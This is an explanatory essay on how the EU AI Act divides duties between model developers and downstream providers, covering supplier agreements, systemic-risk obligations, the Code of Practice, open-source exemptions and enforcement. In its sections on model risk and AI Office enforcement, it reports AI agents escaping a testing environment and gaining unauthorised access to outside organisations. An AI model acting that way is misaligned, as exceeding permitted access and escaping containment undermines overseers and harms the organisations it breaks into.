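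The original provider can avoid having to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A software firm that does so anyway becomes the provider of the high-risk system and has no right to help under this paragraph of the Act. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to point out much the same regulatory risk, but here the risk depends on the original provider's terms and applies however the firm obtained the system.

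Article 25(4) covers suppliers more broadly. The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amending text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, making clear that model developers are included. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

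Trade secrets limit the duties to share information, but the drafting is untidy. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3, although paragraph 3 contains no duty to share anything. For agreements under paragraph 4, Schnurr relies on a recital instead. He counts model weights among the assets a supplier may legitimately protect, so a downstream developer could not easily use Article 25(4) to demand them.

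Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk rules. Until it applies, the software firm in the example can rely on the laboratory's general documentation under Article 53(1)(b) and on whatever else it can negotiate.

### Information that passes through several companies

A high-risk provider often does not know its suppliers, though Article 25(4) seems to assume that it does. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, runs on OpenAI's GPT model. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on a system like this has a contract with the company that sells the system, but may have none with the company that trained the model.

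Schnurr compares two ways of getting the information to the firm. In a bilateral arrangement, the firm makes a separate agreement with each supplier, as the wording of Article 25(4) suggests. In a chain-based arrangement, the firm deals only with the system's vendor, and the vendor collects the information from the model developer. Schnurr prefers the chain-based arrangement because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. An AI agent may use several models and call a search engine while it works, and the search company may not know it is contributing to a hiring decision.

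Article 25(4) does not specify what the model developer must provide to the vendor in the middle, so the firm depends on a contract to which it is not a party. Article 53(1)(b) partly fills this gap by requiring the developer to give its standard documentation to any company that builds the model into a system, but details specific to recruitment might still not reach the firm.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider about the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or their knowledge of the customer's plans contradicted this. A provider could ask only for what it needed to meet a specific duty, though it could ask for more from suppliers whose products had more influence on the system's risks. These limits would protect suppliers from speculative requests, and would also suit Microsoft,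 one of the companies that supported the series.

Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive material to a trusted third party or a regulator, which would check it without passing it on. This might settle part of the argument over model transfer, because an independent examiner could study a model in depth while the developer kept the weights. The parties could arrange for a third party by contract, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need further guidance, because Article 25(4) gives no separate basis for it.

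### When a developer withholds information

Schnurr reported in June 2026 that downstream developers were already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties. The AI Office began its own formal checks that summer. It sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, takes the requests to mean that the AI Office now expects the required documentation to be ready.

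A downstream developer that does not receive adequate documentation can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the firm to complete a form, identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint, with supporting documents if possible. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a small firm whose product depends on one laboratory's API may still worry that the laboratory could guess from the facts who had complained.

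The AI Office has powers that the firm lacks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office can obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the firm can complain to the Office only about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55. It could complain that a laboratory's documentation was inadequate, but not that the laboratory had refused the technical access the firm's high-risk system needed under Article 25.

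## What the model developer owes

France proposed in May 2022 that developers of general-purpose models should assess their own conformity. Engler and Renda argued in their second recommendation that even a careful, well-funded developer could not do this, because it would have to anticipate every product its customers might build and the setting in which each would run. A firm that makes a recruitment tool, by contrast, can test it on job applications. They also worried that a software firm might assume its own product complied because the model inside it had passed an assessment, and they wanted the Council's text to warn against this.

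Engler and Renda proposed "soft commitments" for developers. The main one was a voluntary code of conduct, similar to those the draft Act already provided for AI that was not high-risk. A developer that adopted the code would follow the principles of trustworthy AI and explain to customers how to do the same when using the model. The developer's commitments would be limited to what it could know when it released the model.

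The same recommendation also suggests requiring developers to state which uses they intended when they designed and trained a model, and perhaps which uses they considered unsafe. Elsewhere, Engler and Renda mention internal checks on a model's trustworthiness and information about its expected accuracy as possible obligations. They compare these with practice in medicines and chemicals, where producers are not normally liable for misuse but increasingly have to consider foreseeable misuse. Engler and Renda do not settle which of these duties would be binding and which optional.

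Engler and Renda's argument about foresight shows only that a developer cannot certify every use of its model in advance. Even without knowing who its customers will be, the developer can test whether the model explains how to make a nerve agent or repeats personal data from its training set.

### Whether the risk comes from the use or the model

The second recommendation makes most sense if harm arises mainly from particular uses. Engler and Renda wrote that many risks depend on what a system is used for, and their main concern about general-purpose models was that companies would use poorly documented ones for high-risk purposes. On this view, the company that chooses the use should bear the duties, and the model developer should mostly supply information.

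This was easier to believe given how Engler and Renda saw the technology in 2022. They described general-purpose models as "generally highly limited to a select number of tasks". They thought the models could not handle kinds of data absent from their training, and that basic limits in understanding would be hard to overcome.

Companies now run such models as agents that operate computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also says that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The OpenAI case is hard to fit into a law that regulates uses, because the agent was in a test and no downstream developer had given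 it a high-risk purpose.

Critics had argued well before these incidents that some risks originate with the developer. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a brief signed by more than 50 experts and organisations. It argued that developers create risks through their choice of data and design, so regulation should cover development as well as applications. It also argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not release developers from responsibility. The law professor Lilian Edwards had argued in a 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the draft Act treated AI too much like a finished product and should distribute responsibility across the AI life cycle. Engler and Renda cite her paper, but only for the suggestion that "deployer" would be a better word than "user".

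Engler and Renda offered a partial answer to flaws that a product inherits from its model, such as biased training data. The laboratory would document the model, and the downstream developer would use the documentation to find and correct the flaw. This does not help when a model causes harm with no downstream developer involved. Engler's later proposal to make developers hand over their models has the same limitation.

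### Binding duties for every developer

The final Act does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models, which is consistent with Engler and Renda's position. But it places binding duties on every developer of such a model, whatever customers use the model for. Besides the documentation for authorities and downstream developers, the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. Developers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. They can do this without predicting how customers will use their models.

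Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale through the value chain. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, such models might, for example, make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or might escape their developer's control.

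Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* describes two ways a model can enter this category under Article 51. The model may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each parameter and each token of training data:

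- A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6×10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.
- The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses about 1.2×10²⁵ operations, which is above it.

Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A laboratory with better methods might train a very capable model below the threshold, and the Commission's power to designate models is meant for such cases. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

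Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor, report and deal with serious incidents; and have adequate cybersecurity. According to Prighter, the risk duty is worded to cover risks from developing a model or putting it on the market, as well as risks from its use. This is a clear departure from the thinking of 2022, because the developer's responsibility no longer depends on what a customer does.

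### Two kinds of voluntary code

Engler and Renda recommended a voluntary code in place of most binding duties. The EU now has a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but developers can use it to show that they comply with duties they have anyway.

The difference matters most for a developer that refuses to sign a code. The 2022 proposal would have required little of that developer beyond, perhaps, a statement of intended uses. The final Act still requires it to meet all the obligations in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if its model has systemic risk. The European Commission expects the developer to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the Code. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

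Oversight is simpler for a developer that signs the Code, because the Commission concentrates on whether the developer follows it. The developer can withdraw its signature at any time, but its legal duties stay the same. The Code therefore provides some of the legal certainty that Engler and Renda wanted. It is also easier to revise than the Act, and the AI Office plans to review it at least every two years.

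The Code has three chapters. All model developers can use the chapters on transparency and copyright, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models have systemic risk. These developers set out how they will manage that risk in a Safety and Security Framework. They also promise cybersecurity measures.

The chapter also includes a commitment on the company's internal organisation, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines. A developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements function. It has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a balanced attitude to risk among them. A company can do this without knowing its customers' plans, so Engler and Renda's objection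 about unforeseeable uses does not apply here.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first group of signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies would have had almost no duties if the Code had been the only source of them.

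### How the AI Office has used its powers

In August 2026, the AI Office made its first formal requests for information, which covered much more than paperwork. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked these developers how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said the Commission had not asked every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

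The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It approached developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The duty to publish this summary had applied to new models since August 2025, but Euractiv had found that many developers published only cursory information or none. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine. This counts against soft commitments, because even a binding duty produced patchy results during the year when nobody could enforce it, and under a voluntary code the Commission would have had no stronger measure to use.

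The Commission can do more than impose fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", after a journalist asked him about the incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases.

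The amended text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose unreleased model escaped from a closed test could rely on this exclusion. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and that a test is no longer closed once it reaches another company's computers. If the exclusion applies, the Act will have a gap for incidents in which the developer is the only company involved.

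### The exemption for open-source models

Engler and Renda's fourth recommendation was that placing AI online as free and open-source software should be exempt from the Act. The exemption would cover releasing the entire model for download under an open licence, but not offering free access through an API. Anyone who then used the model in a regulated way would still have to follow the Act. For example, if an employer built a recruitment tool on a downloaded model, the employer would be the only high-risk provider.

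Engler and Renda argued that open release lets many people improve and evaluate a model, and that regulating it would hold back research and reduce public scrutiny of widely used methods. Some open-source developers are loose groups of academics and volunteers in many countries, which makes them hard to regulate. The French proposal contained exemptions, but Engler and Renda feared developers would not know whether they qualified and would stop publishing. The recommendation also fits their case against API access, since a firm that has downloaded a model can examine it.

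The exemption has several weaknesses:

- Regulating use works for employers and banks, but not for someone who downloads a model to commit fraud. The Act also leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes.
- A recall order might stop further downloads from the developer's website, but it would not remove the copies that others already hold.
- Large companies would benefit as well as volunteers. Engler and Renda themselves note that companies release models openly to gain prestige and to create a supply of engineers trained on their systems.
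- They call documentation of a model's training data "very valuable", but their exemption would remove any duty to provide it.

For open-source models too large for a small firm to examine, Engler and Renda suggested that the firm might rely on third-party audits.

The final Act adopts part of the recommendation, with separate rules for systems and models. Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans or the disclosure rules. This exemption is narrower than the one Engler and Renda proposed. A company that publishes an open-source tool for ranking job applicants can still be the provider of a high-risk system, because supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market even if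 it is free. Under Engler and Renda's proposal, only whoever used the tool would have had duties.

For *models*, Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties but keeps the ones on copyright and training data. The exemption disappears if the model has systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
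| Documentation for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

This arrangement addresses some of the objections. The public still learns something about the training data, which it could not discover from the weights. Developers of the most capable models must assess the risks, which matters more when they cannot recall a model after release. But a downstream developer that builds on an ordinary open-source model has no right to documentation under Article 53, although it may need some to meet its own obligations for high-risk systems.

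To qualify for the exemption, the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), even a model that is free to download does not count as open source if its licence permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or restricts companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission.

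### How the report was received

Open Future, a European think tank that promotes openness online, published *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) on the day the report appeared. It highlighted the voluntary code and the open-source exemption, and quoted the case for the exemption at length without giving its own view.

The final Act's treatment of open source resembles the report's fourth recommendation, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced legislators, because the Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed exempting open-source release. Engler and Renda cite the committee's amendments with approval. In their negotiating positions, the Council and Parliament both moved away from the report's advice on the duties of model developers.
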